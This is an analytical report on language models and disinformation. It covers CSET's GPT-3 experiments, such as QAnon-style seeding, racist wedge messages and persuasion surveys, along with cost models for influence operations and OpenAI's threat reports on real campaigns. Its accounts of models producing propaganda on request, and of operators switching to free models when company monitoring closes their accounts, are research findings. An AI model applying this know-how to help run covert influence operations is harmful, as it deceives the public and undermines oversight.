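### Slanted news, conspiracies and insults

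For the manipulation task, the researchers took five Associated Press articles about different events and told GPT-3 to rewrite them with a strong slant for or against their subject. Lohn and Musser's slides include a report from 6 January 2021 that Donald Trump had not asked his supporters to disperse after they stormed the Capitol. In GPT-3's version, headed "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed", Trump was saddened by the chaos and wanted everyone to be peaceful, but understood that people could get carried away.

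The rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). The test used only five source articles, too few to show how well GPT-3 would do on news in general. The journalist who interviewed Lohn thought the model had written new, often vague, stories on similar themes more than it had reworked the original reports. Such stories may be good enough for a partisan website, but they would be less useful to someone who wanted to keep the facts of a true story and change only how readers interpreted them.

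Seeding meant inventing material for a conspiracy theory. The researchers chose QAnon, whose followers interpret cryptic posts by an anonymous "Q" who claims to be a government insider. Their prompt asked for messages from such an insider that would help readers find the truth without directly revealing any secrets, then gave examples. GPT-3 wrote short, leading questions like those in the examples and named Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton. Musser noted that the team had not mentioned Abedin in anything it entered. The model had evidently learned the theory's villains from its training text.

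For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test these invented narratives on the public. Vice quotes their argument that spreading many narratives might improve the odds of one going viral. If each story had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching on, independent of the others, a thousand stories would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Their chances probably wouldn't be independent, because stories posted by the same obscure accounts would tend to fail together.

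The wedging task required GPT-3 to write messages for members of particular racial, religious or other groups. It used stereotypes and racist language, which CSET singled out as especially concerning. A person still had to work out the prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests for comparing models, later reused 11 of them. CSET's finding that a team could write credible messages in minutes is good evidence that the work was quick, but it doesn't show whether the people targeted would have acted on the messages.

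### Five messages about China

Persuasion was the task closest to what OpenAI had feared. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against two policies, withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers chose which arguments to use. One argument against sanctions was that they were senseless self-harm that would make it harder for China to cooperate on climate change. Some arguments were tailored to the reader's political leanings.

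The researchers tested the arguments in a survey of Americans. Infosecurity Magazine gives the sample size as around 1,700, while Dunhill gives it as 1,171. Respondents found the arguments at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, regardless of their politics. The figure rose to 70% when the argument agreed with the respondent's views.

In the most striking result, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China was twice as high among those who had read five of GPT-3's messages as in a control group. Breaking Defense, however, reports that the researchers found a smaller effect, with readers of the anti-sanctions arguments 50% more likely than the control group to oppose sanctions. If 20 out of every 100 people in the control group were opposed, the number among readers would be 40 by the first account and 30 by the second. Either would be a large change for a few sentences of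 text, but people with no firm opinion could account for much of it, so it wouldn't necessarily mean that supporters of sanctions had become opponents.

The result contrasts with the GPT-2 studies by Kreps and colleagues, in which machine-written news did little to change views on policy. GPT-3 produced better writing than GPT-2, but the tasks also differed. Kreps and colleagues showed people a news story, while CSET showed them five arguments for the same side. CSET also chose subjects that were not usually partisan. Many Americans had probably given little thought to sanctions on China, and people without a settled view are easier to persuade than people who already have one on abortion or guns.

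The Next Web (2021) doubted the result, asking whether people came to believe the messages because of GPT-3's text or would have done so without it. The control group answers part of that, since it shows roughly what people thought without the messages. But Lohn and Musser told SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet that mentioned an argument would have had a similar effect. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that reading five one-sided arguments changes survey answers, and that GPT-3 can write arguments good enough for the purpose. It doesn't show that a propagandist gains any persuasive power by replacing a human writer. (Goldstein and colleagues later made that comparison, using real propaganda, in an experiment described by Stanford HAI.)

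The people surveyed had also agreed to read the messages, and they received all five. If each message had a one-in-ten chance of reaching a particular person on a social network, only one person in 100,000 would see all five. If the operator sent a hundred different messages at the same odds, about 98% of people would see at least five. Generating many messages might therefore matter even if each is no better than a human's. But the operator would need to post them all without losing the accounts. Lohn and Musser calculated that supplying 1% of the messages on a service with 850 million posts a day would take about 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour.

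The survey also did not establish how long the change lasted, as Musser acknowledged. People who have just read five arguments against a policy have them fresh in mind when they answer, and some may guess what answer the researchers are looking for. A week later they might have forgotten the messages or heard the other side.

### Why mistakes mattered less

GPT-3 invented facts, lost focus in long texts and tended towards extreme opinions. These faults are serious in a reference work or a customer service program, but the researchers thought they mattered less in propaganda, where falsehood may be the purpose, most messages are short, and an extreme opinion may be what the operator wants. They even found that extreme headlines controlled the model more effectively than neutral ones, which gave less indication of what kind of article to write and so produced more varied results. As Dunhill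 reports, they tentatively concluded that systems like GPT-3 seemed better suited to disinformation, at least in its least subtle forms, than to information.

An editor could remove many of the remaining errors. In one experiment, the researchers had a model write a news story about the police action against protesters in Lafayette Park, Washington, in June 2020, and the story referred to "Mayor Trump". After the researchers checked it for such mistakes, most of their colleagues at CSET found it difficult to tell whether a person or a machine had written it.

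This argument is convincing for slogans and conspiracy theories, but less so for other kinds of deception. Someone who impersonates a local activist for months has to remember the activist's job, town and earlier opinions. Propaganda also tends to exploit current events. OpenAI had collected GPT-3's training text before the pandemic, so the model handled COVID-19 poorly while the disease dominated the news. A prompt could supply the missing facts, as the Associated Press articles did in the manipulation task, but someone had to find those facts and check how the model used them.

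As OpenAI pointed out in 2020, the need to check every text also limits how far an operation can grow. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* adds that extensive editing might be as expensive and risky as hiring people to write. CSET's study shows that one person with GPT-3 could produce usable text quickly, but it does not show how much money that would save.

CSET called its results a low-end estimate, because a hostile government could spend more, had better technical resources and would not share the researchers' ethical scruples. This is reasonable for the quality of the writing, since a government could fine-tune a model of GPT-3's size, which CSET had not been able to do, and its staff would get better at writing prompts. But the persuasive effect measured in the survey could easily be larger than anything a real campaign would achieve, because a real campaign would also have to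 get its messages noticed and read, and keep its accounts alive. CSET described a future of automated propaganda as plausible but not inevitable, and said it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to use such systems.

### Letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's news stories, and Douglas Kriner, also a professor of government at Cornell, tested GPT-3 by emailing its letters to legislators instead of running a survey. Their 2020 experiment covered gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. Undergraduates wrote letters for the left-wing and right-wing positions on each issue. Kreps and Kriner then trained GPT-3 on 12 of these letters, one for each position, and had it write 100 letters for each position, or 1,200 in all, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023).

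A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, roughly four or five each, alternating between human and machine letters. Kreps and Kriner measured credibility by the reply rate, reasoning that a busy legislator would ignore an obviously robotic or nonsensical message.

Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant but small, with GPT-3 getting about 11% fewer replies per letter. Kreps and Kriner report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the rates were virtually identical for gun control and health. GPT-3 did slightly better on education, though that could have been chance. Its reply rates on policing, reproductive rights and taxes were lower, but only by about four percentage points.

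This is stronger evidence than a survey because the recipients were real officials doing their ordinary work and the experiment compared GPT-3 with human writers. Some of GPT-3's letters were bad. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Others lacked any detail about the district, and some legislators in small districts could spot a fake from an unfamiliar name. According to the paper, avoiding such mistakes would require a person to check the output, as in CSET's human-machine team.

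Students, not real constituents, had written the human letters to order, so the experiment compared two kinds of astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. GPT-3 could nearly match a student without anyone having to write each letter. Like Weiss's comments, its letters could all be different, an advantage over the templates that lobbying groups already give their members.

A reply is also a weak sign of influence. Staff can send a standard answer without believing the letter or mentioning it to the legislator, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote or a priority. It does show that messages can reach their targets without a network of fake social media accounts, if the targets publish an email address and feel obliged to read what arrives. Kreps was fairly relaxed about this. She suggested that moving from posted letters to email had been a bigger change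 than moving from email templates to GPT-3, and she expected democratic institutions to adapt again.

### True and false tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) more directly tested CSET's suggestion that GPT-3 was better at producing disinformation than accurate information. They asked GPT-3 for true and false tweets on 11 subjects that attract misinformation, including vaccines, climate change and the idea that the Earth is flat, and searched Twitter for human tweets of both kinds. The final set had 220 tweets, with 55 true and 55 false ones from each source.

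GPT-3 wrote disinformation in response to 80 of 102 requests for it, and accurate information in response to 99 of 101. The researchers used only the tweets that met the request. A propagandist would likewise have had to discard about one in five of the tweets GPT-3 wrote when asked for disinformation.

The analysis covered 697 people, mostly from English-speaking countries and mostly with a university degree. They judged whether tweets were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Overall, they did no better than chance at telling human tweets from GPT-3's. They identified human tweets correctly 63% of the time and GPT-3's only 37% of the time because, like the readers of Weiss's Medicaid comments, they tended to assume that a person had written what they were reading.

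Their judgements of truth are more informative. The scores that Spitale and colleagues report can be turned into the share of tweets that respondents took to be true:

| Tweets | Written by GPT-3 | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84% | 72% |
| False | 11% | 8% |

People mistook GPT-3's false tweets for true slightly more often than human-written ones, by 3 tweets in every 100. The difference was statistically significant, but Spitale and colleagues called the effect small. GPT-3 had a larger advantage with true tweets: people recognized 12 more in every 100 as true than they did with human-written ones. The researchers suggested that GPT-3's text might be easier to read and understand, and respondents did judge its tweets faster, in about 20 seconds on average compared with 26 for human ones.

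So people were better at separating truth from falsehood when GPT-3 had written the tweets. The share of accurate tweets they accepted exceeded the share of false ones by 73 percentage points for GPT-3 and 64 for human authors. This doesn't fit CSET's description of GPT-3 as a natural fabulist. GPT-3 seems to have made most claims a little more believable, and true ones considerably more so.

The comparison calls for caution because the human tweets came from a search, and a professional propagandist might have written more deceptive ones. Respondents also knew that some of the tweets were false, and they rejected about nine in ten of the false ones. Without that warning, the same text might deceive more people on a social network. But someone can judge a tweet about vaccines to be true in a quiz and still be far from refusing a vaccine.

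A propagandist would not post true and false tweets in equal numbers. For someone who only wants to spread falsehoods, the relevant figures are 11% and 8%, so GPT-3 helps little unless it also lets them publish far more.

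## Whether writing was the costly part of disinformation

OpenAI warned in February 2019 that new technologies were "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". Generating content is only one of the costs of waging a campaign, which also has to pay for accounts, managers and ways of getting posts in front of readers. Even if the text were free, most of the expense could remain. In November, Solaiman and colleagues repeated the worry about cheaper campaigns and admitted that OpenAI had been unsure how to characterise the risk.

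Experts at a workshop in 2020 disagreed about it too. Some thought human writers might still be the cheaper option for propaganda, others thought machines would be much cheaper, and they agreed that someone should investigate. Micah Musser, a co-author of CSET's study of GPT-3, made the first detailed attempt for text in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). (An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it.)

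### Writing posts and checking drafts

Someone usually has to check a language model's drafts, so the saving depends on how many of them are usable. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker earns $12 an hour and can either write 10 posts or check 60 drafts in that time, and that running the model is free. A hand-written post then costs $1.20, and checking a draft costs 20 cents.

If half the drafts are usable, the worker checks two for every post, which costs 40 cents. If only a tenth are usable, the worker checks ten, and the post costs $2.00, which is more than it would cost to write by hand. The two methods cost the same when one draft in six is usable, because the worker can check six drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

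Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report by researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, give the general rule. If a person can review *L*ᵣ drafts or write *L*ₕ posts in an hour, and a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the model saves money when

*L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ > 1/*p*

They thought this condition was easy to meet. If a fifth of the drafts are usable, a person only has to read posts more than five times as fast as they write them.

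Musser's version adds the cost of running the model. The model is cheaper when

(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The left side is the cost of generating and checking one draft, divided by the share of drafts that are usable, and the right side is the cost of writing a post by hand.

| Variable | Meaning | Range | Where Musser got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda outfits |
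| *L* | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | Press reports about the same outfits |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt for and check drafts than write posts | 2 to 10 | Studies of programmers using AI to write code |
| *IC* | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | Prices charged by AI companies in 2023, with an allowance for running a model privately |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | Left open | |

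The wage and output figures come from a few accounts from inside these outfits. For example, a reporter for the St Petersburg publication Fontanka got a job offer in 2022 from Cyber Front Z, which expected 200 comments a shift. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the wage and output ranges and calculated an average cost of 44 cents per hand-written post.

On average, a model started to save money when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Almost all of that spread comes from α, which Musser had to borrow from programmers because nobody had timed propagandists. A model that was usable 75% of the time would cut the cost of content by about two-thirds, saving $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets. (The range here is even wider, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.)

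The $3 million saving is about two-thirds of a writing bill of only $4.4 million or so. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation CSET had in mind, reportedly had a budget of $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it for cash payments, which Musser took to be mostly salaries. If that entire half had gone to writers, a two-thirds cut in the cost of writing would have reduced the total budget by a third. Some of the agency's 600 employees surely did other work, so the real saving would have been smaller. Musser said explicitly that the model covers only content, and that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more.

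### A reasonable sample is not yet a usable post

GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects, but that rate can't be compared directly with Musser's 25%, because OpenAI was judging whether the model had continued a passage sensibly. A propagandist needs a post that argues for the right side, suits its fake author, and gets this week's news right. If the prompt is a complaint about a politician, a fluent defence of that politician is a reasonable continuation, but a propagandist working against the politician couldn't use it.

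Suppose half the drafts are sensible, 60% of those take the intended side, and half of those that do also fit the persona and the facts. Then 15% of the drafts are usable. At the wages in the invented example, each usable post would cost $1.33, slightly more than writing one by hand.

GPT-2, like GPT-3, lacked information about recent events. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that it was still difficult to get a language model to produce convincing messages consistently without significant human oversight.

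However, the usable share depends on the job as well as the model. Musser counts a draft as usable if it needs only a light edit, and an operator can raise the share by spending more time on prompts, but then gets through fewer drafts per hour. Fine-tuning also helps. Weiss kept 48% of the Medicaid comments he read from a fine-tuned version of the smallest GPT-2, so the method would have saved time for anyone who could check a comment in less than about half the time it took to write one. Someone who only wants to disrupt a discussion may not mind if some posts are nonsense, and then nobody has to check them.

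GPT-2 was therefore probably worth using for repetitive jobs with plenty of training examples, but its value for most other jobs was doubtful. GPT-3 was well past the threshold for being worth using. Musser cites an experiment in which 16 of its 18 articles (89%) made the intended point, though that is a low standard.

Later models weakened the assumption that a person has to check the drafts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) concluded that fully automated production of influence content was already feasible, even with small models that suit operators who want to stay hidden. In Musser's model, a post costs about one cent without a human checker, compared with 44 cents when written by hand. OpenAI was right that the cost of writing would fall, though its warning came early.

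### What it costs a propagandist to lose a model

Musser also estimated how much a developer could raise a propagandist's costs by restricting access. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close suspicious accounts. Musser assumed that the propagandist would lose between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time with each closure.

If the propagandist's only alternative is writing by hand, the company would need about a 4% chance of catching each draft to make a model with 75% usable output not worth using. Monitoring could then add from under $1 million to about $3.5 million to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign, depending on how good the model is. But if the propagandist can download a free model that performs 90% as well, and both models produce usable text more than half the time, the most monitoring can add is less than $250,000,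 because beyond that point the propagandist would switch to the free model.

The same reasoning applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the invented example, a withheld model with 50% usable output would produce posts at 40 cents each. If a public model manages 40%, its posts cost 50 cents, so withholding the better model adds 10 cents to the propagandist's cost per post. With no public model, the propagandist goes back to writing by hand, and withholding adds 80 cents. How much OpenAI hindered propagandists by withholding the largest GPT-2 therefore depended heavily on how good the best free alternative was at the time.

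A government could train its own model, but Musser doubted that propaganda alone would justify the expense. Fine-tuning an open model might cost $600. Training one from scratch at GPT-3's estimated cost of $4.6 million would pay off only after roughly 410 million posts, even if every draft were usable. By one estimate that Musser cites, the Chinese government posts about 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, and none would recoup the investment. Governments may want their own models for reasons other than saving money, so Musser's argument about incentives does not predict that they won't train them.

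### Millions of fake comments without a language model

Propagandists could already produce messages in large volumes two years before GPT-2 existed. An investigation published in May 2021 by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, found that about 18 million of the 22 million comments in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on repealing net neutrality were fake.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents each, close to Musser's 44 cents for a hand-written post, but the money was meant to pay for people's consent rather than for writing. The coalition hired companies that were supposed to use prizes such as gift cards to recruit real people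 who would agree to have comments submitted in their names.

The companies faked the consent instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes an advertising firm that claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from records it had supplied for an earlier consultation. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Internal documents quoted by Fortune (2021) show that the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

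One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student and the industry campaign together account for about nine in ten of the fake comments.

Musser estimated from data released by Twitter that before December 2021, accounts linked to Saudi Arabia had posted about 17 million tweets and accounts linked to Egypt about 7 million. Many were automated quotations from the Quran, so they cost nothing to write.

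So anyone willing to repeat text had plenty of it. But the net neutrality case is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach an audience, because the commission had to accept whatever it received. On a social network, an operator might post a million messages that nobody sees.

### Distribution and demand

Sayash Kapoor, the lead author of the 2024 paper on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan think the hard part of disinformation is reaching an audience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they argue that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI doesn't make distribution any cheaper. In a summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they say bad actors gain "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

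Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is an AI-generated picture from 2023 that falsely showed an explosion near the Pentagon. It was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into each other, but it caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. They point out that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, or that the hoaxer could have paid an artist for ten minutes' work. The picture spread because it came from a Twitter account whose blue check mark made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it.

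The example supports their claim that the picture's quality hardly mattered. It is weaker support for the claim that distribution is expensive, since they also complain that Twitter had made verified accounts cheap and easy to get. The cost of distribution depends on how well platforms guard against fake accounts, which can change quickly. Their essay doesn't estimate either cost, so it can't show how large the difference was in 2019.

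Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that even wide distribution would achieve little without demand for misinformation. They say that more misinformation leads to more reading of it only if people want more than they can find or if it is in short supply, and they see no sign of either. Misinformation is plentiful and usually free, yet the average internet user reads very little of it. A small group of committed partisans and people who distrust institutions does most of the reading. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that supply isn't what determines belief.

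Simon and colleagues also doubt that better-written misinformation would change the balance, because AI can improve reliable news as well. Suppose people read 95 reliable articles for every 5 misleading ones. If AI makes reliable news 1% more widely read, readership of misinformation has to rise 19% to add as many readings. Simon and colleagues estimate that misinformation would have to gain 20 to 100 times as much as reliable news. But this ratio is a poor measure of damage, because extra reliable news read by one person does not undo the harm to another who believed a fake.

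The argument from demand applies better to websites that people choose to visit than to covert operations, which try to put messages where people already are, such as the replies under a popular post or a trending hashtag. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, received fake comments without seeking them out. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media. They leave out chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, which they consider too speculative to discuss.

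### What cheap text buys besides volume

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models will help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, still takes the opposite view. It assumes that the cost and slowness of writing by hand used to limit such operations, and it cites Goldstein and colleagues and CSET for this rather than accounts of any actual operation.

Goldstein and colleagues have some evidence that good writing was scarce, even for a state. Russian military intelligence ran a fake news site called the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented journalists who offered articles to sympathetic publications. The invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. An editor who had received one of the articles asked about the copying, got a strange answer and started to investigate, which helped to expose the site. The intelligence service could have afforded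 more writers, but it copied articles anyway. A model that wrote a new article in seconds would have removed the need to copy.

Copying was also a weakness in short posts. Networks of automated accounts often gave themselves away by posting identical text, and Twitter changed how it chose trending topics to reduce their influence. Some states then moved to fewer, more carefully developed fake people, who need much more original writing. Cheap, varied text would let an operator run many accounts that each seemed to be a different person, so a small group could look like a large one. Platforms could still use the internet addresses and timing of the posts to look for these networks.

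Language models also help foreign operators write more fluently, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede. These operators make mistakes with slang and idiom that native speakers notice, and hiring fluent writers is expensive and risky. Musser's cost model leaves out this kind of improvement, so it may understate how much a language model is worth to a foreign propagandist.

Cheaper text can also make new tactics affordable, which is the best answer to the claim that AI only reduces costs. A website could show a different version of a story to each combination of ten age and sex groups, fifty states and three party affiliations, or 1,500 versions in all. If a writer on $12 an hour needs two hours for each version, the story costs $36,000, and hardly anyone would bother. If a machine writes the drafts, each draft takes five minutes to check and half are usable, the cost falls to $3,000. Goldstein and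 colleagues caution that the value of tailoring articles depends on how much more persuasive it makes them. Simon and colleagues think it makes little difference, since studies of personalised political advertising have found small and inconsistent effects.

Conversation is even harder to do by hand, because a person has to reply to each target. Goldstein and colleagues thought chatbots could become an important means of influence, and cited a study in which talking to one had changed people's intentions about getting a COVID-19 vaccine. But they also listed "little interactivity or long-range dialogue" among the limits of the best language models in 2022. GPT-2 could produce varied text, as Weiss's comments showed, but it was far from able to sustain a conversation.

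Cheap text may also reduce the cost of distribution, contrary to what Kapoor and Narayanan argue. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central organiser uses AI to write a different message for each of many real supporters, who post them from their own accounts. The supporters already have friends and followers, so the organiser doesn't have to build a network of fake people. If the supporters read the messages before posting, they also check them for free, which removes the largest cost in Musser's model.

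## What influence operations did with language models

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, propagandists no longer needed technical skill to generate posts with a capable language model. Within months, a network of fake accounts revealed itself by publishing the chatbot's refusals.

Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who studied social media bots at Indiana University, searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when declining requests. Many of the posts were from people quoting the chatbot, but others were from accounts that had apparently posted its answers without anyone reading them. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer identified a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. The accounts used stolen pictures, replied to and retweeted each other,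 and steered readers to suspicious websites.

Programs for recognising machine-written text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones. Their similar behaviour gave them away. Fox8 is solid evidence that someone had adopted a language model for mass deception, though it looks more like a scheme to make money than a political campaign. A search for leaked refusals finds only careless operators, since filtering out one phrase would have hidden the whole network.

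### A propaganda site before and after GPT-3

The clearest evidence of how a language model changed a propagandist's work comes from DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as a Washington news outlet. Its journalists were fictitious, and until September 2023 it mostly copied its articles from elsewhere. Its operators then began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories with a slant. Researchers could date the change because the operators left traces of the model in some published articles.

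Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the two periods in *Generative propaganda*, published in PNAS Nexus. After the switch, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In their survey experiment, articles from after the switch were as persuasive as those from before it.

GPT-3 increased the amount of propaganda without reducing its effect on readers. That helped the operators, because the site's earlier articles were largely copied from professional journalists. But the survey gave the articles to its participants, so it can't show whether anyone else read the extra ones. A comparison of one site over time also cannot fully separate GPT-3's effect from other changes that autumn, including the start of the war in Gaza in October, which gave every news site more to write about.

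DCWeekly did reach a large audience at least once. In November 2023 it published a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money, and the BBC reported the following month that members of the US Congress had repeated the claim. The story started with a video on an obscure YouTube channel and did not need a language model. The site used GPT-3 to produce hundreds of ordinary-looking articles around the story, so visitors who clicked on it found what seemed to be a working newspaper.

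### The Breakout Scale

Since 2024, most public evidence about influence operations' use of language models has come from threat reports, in which an AI company, platform or security firm describes misuse it found and stopped. OpenAI rates the operations in its reports on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, where he has co-written threat reports that use the scale.

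| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or carries a risk of violence |

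The scale measures how far a message travelled. It does not measure how many people believed the message, or directly measure how many saw it. A story that a few hundred people read can reach Category 5 if one of them is a senator who repeats it, while a post with 50,000 views inside one community stays in Category 1. The rating also covers the whole operation, so it can be high even if the language model contributed very little. DCWeekly's yacht story would qualify for Category 5 because politicians repeated it.

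### Five operations in May 2024

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), at the end of May. The company had closed accounts belonging to five operations in the previous three months.

| Operation | Origin | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Fixing code for a Telegram bot; writing short political comments in Russian and English |
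| Doppelganger | Russia | Writing comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; turning articles into Facebook posts |
| Spamouflage | China | Researching social media activity; writing posts in several languages; fixing code for databases and websites |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles, headlines and tags for its website |
| Zero Zeno, run by the company STOIC | Israel | Writing articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites |

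These uses are close to the ones OpenAI predicted in 2019, with translation and programming added. The models let the operators produce more text with fewer language errors than they could have managed alone. All five operations also posted material that they had not generated with AI, such as hand-written text and memes copied from the internet.

None of the operations scored above 2. They posted on several platforms, but hardly any real people shared or answered their posts. Some operators had the model write replies to their own posts, which made the posts look popular without bringing in readers. Others made obvious mistakes, such as publishing the model's refusals, as fox8 had done a year earlier. The models' safeguards also hindered operators. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* reports that Doppelganger tried to make images of European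 politicians and the software refused.

Nimmo, quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*, said that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution, which was the main difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about disinformation in general.

OpenAI went further and said the operations did not appear to have gained meaningfully more engagement or reach because of its services. It had not measured how they would have done without the models, but it didn't need to, because if an operation has almost no real audience, the model cannot have added much to it. The conclusion does depend on how well OpenAI searched for the posts, and the company acknowledged that it did not always know how people distributed the text its products generated.

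### Elections, and a hoax about AI

Governments and journalists had expected 2024 to be the year of AI election propaganda, because more than two billion people were due to vote. By October, OpenAI had found four networks that generated some election content, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), and it put all four in Category 2. An Iranian operation known as STORM-2035 wrote articles and comments about the US election, and most of its posts that OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments. The same was true of comments about Rwanda's election. (Studies of the elections themselves belong with the evidence on persuasion.)

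An operation called A2Z shows that an influence operation could save a lot of labour by using a model and still achieve little. It praised the government of Azerbaijan in about a dozen languages through roughly 150 accounts on X and Facebook. Its operators used OpenAI's models to invent biographies, analyse other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies, and a few of the accounts held short conversations with real people. OpenAI thought that an operation of this size would previously have needed a large team, with more expense and a greater risk of leaks. But its posts with AI-made pictures typically got between zero and five reactions each.

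Another operation, Stop News, reached Category 3 although it did little better on social media. A Russian group, apparently a marketing company, used the models to write articles for websites that posed as British and African news outlets. Most of its accounts on X had fewer than 100 followers. But a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California announced "information partnerships" with its websites. OpenAI did not know how the operators had arranged these partnerships or why. The partnerships still raised the operation's rating, because they showed that real organisations had accepted the sites as genuine.

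The most widely seen deception in the October report was a hoax about AI, probably written by a person. In June 2024 an X account posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credit while arguing for Donald Trump. OpenAI concluded that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. The original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI placed the hoax at the top of Category 3. It succeeded because people wanted to share a story about incompetent Russian trolls. Simon and colleagues think this kind of demand matters more than supply.

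The first sign of a more effective use of language models came in February 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a Chinese operation that placed articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American news outlets, sometimes under the name of a Chinese company. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese operation plant long articles in mainstream media for Latin American readers.

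### Machine-written crowds in 2025

The ratings had hardly changed by June 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered six operations with an influence component, alongside scams and hacking.

| Operation | Likely origin | What OpenAI found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | China | About 10,000 views for typical tweets from its main account; 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
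| High Five | Philippines | Thousands of comments, none with ten or more likes, replies or shares | 2 |
| VAGue Focus | China | Nine X accounts, one with 17,000 followers that it may have acquired with a hijacked account | Low 2 |
| Helgoland Bite | Russia | 1,755 Telegram subscribers and an X account with 27,000 followers | High 2 |
| Uncle Spam | China | Few or no likes on most posts, which argued both sides of US disputes | 2 |
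| STORM-2035 | Iran | 150 to 350 views for a typical tweet, and no likes | 1 |

Sneer Review had the highest engagement numbers, but they were also the most suspect. Part of the operation targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist and critic of Chinese investment, with a TikTok video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for the campaign, and the video displayed 199, so most of those comments probably came from the operation itself. OpenAI said it would lower its rating of the operation if the likes and views turned out to be equally fake. A smear can hurt its target even when few people see it, and the rating scale does not measure that harm.

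In High Five, a marketing company tried to flood comment sections under Philippine news reports with praise for President Marcos and insults aimed at his vice-president. It used ChatGPT to write the comments in bulk, each up to ten words long. The operators placed several hundred comments under one report, out of about 23,000. Weiss had supplied more than half the comments in the Idaho consultation with only 1,001. Generated text can dominate a forum that few people use and that officials have to read much more easily than it can fill a popular news page.

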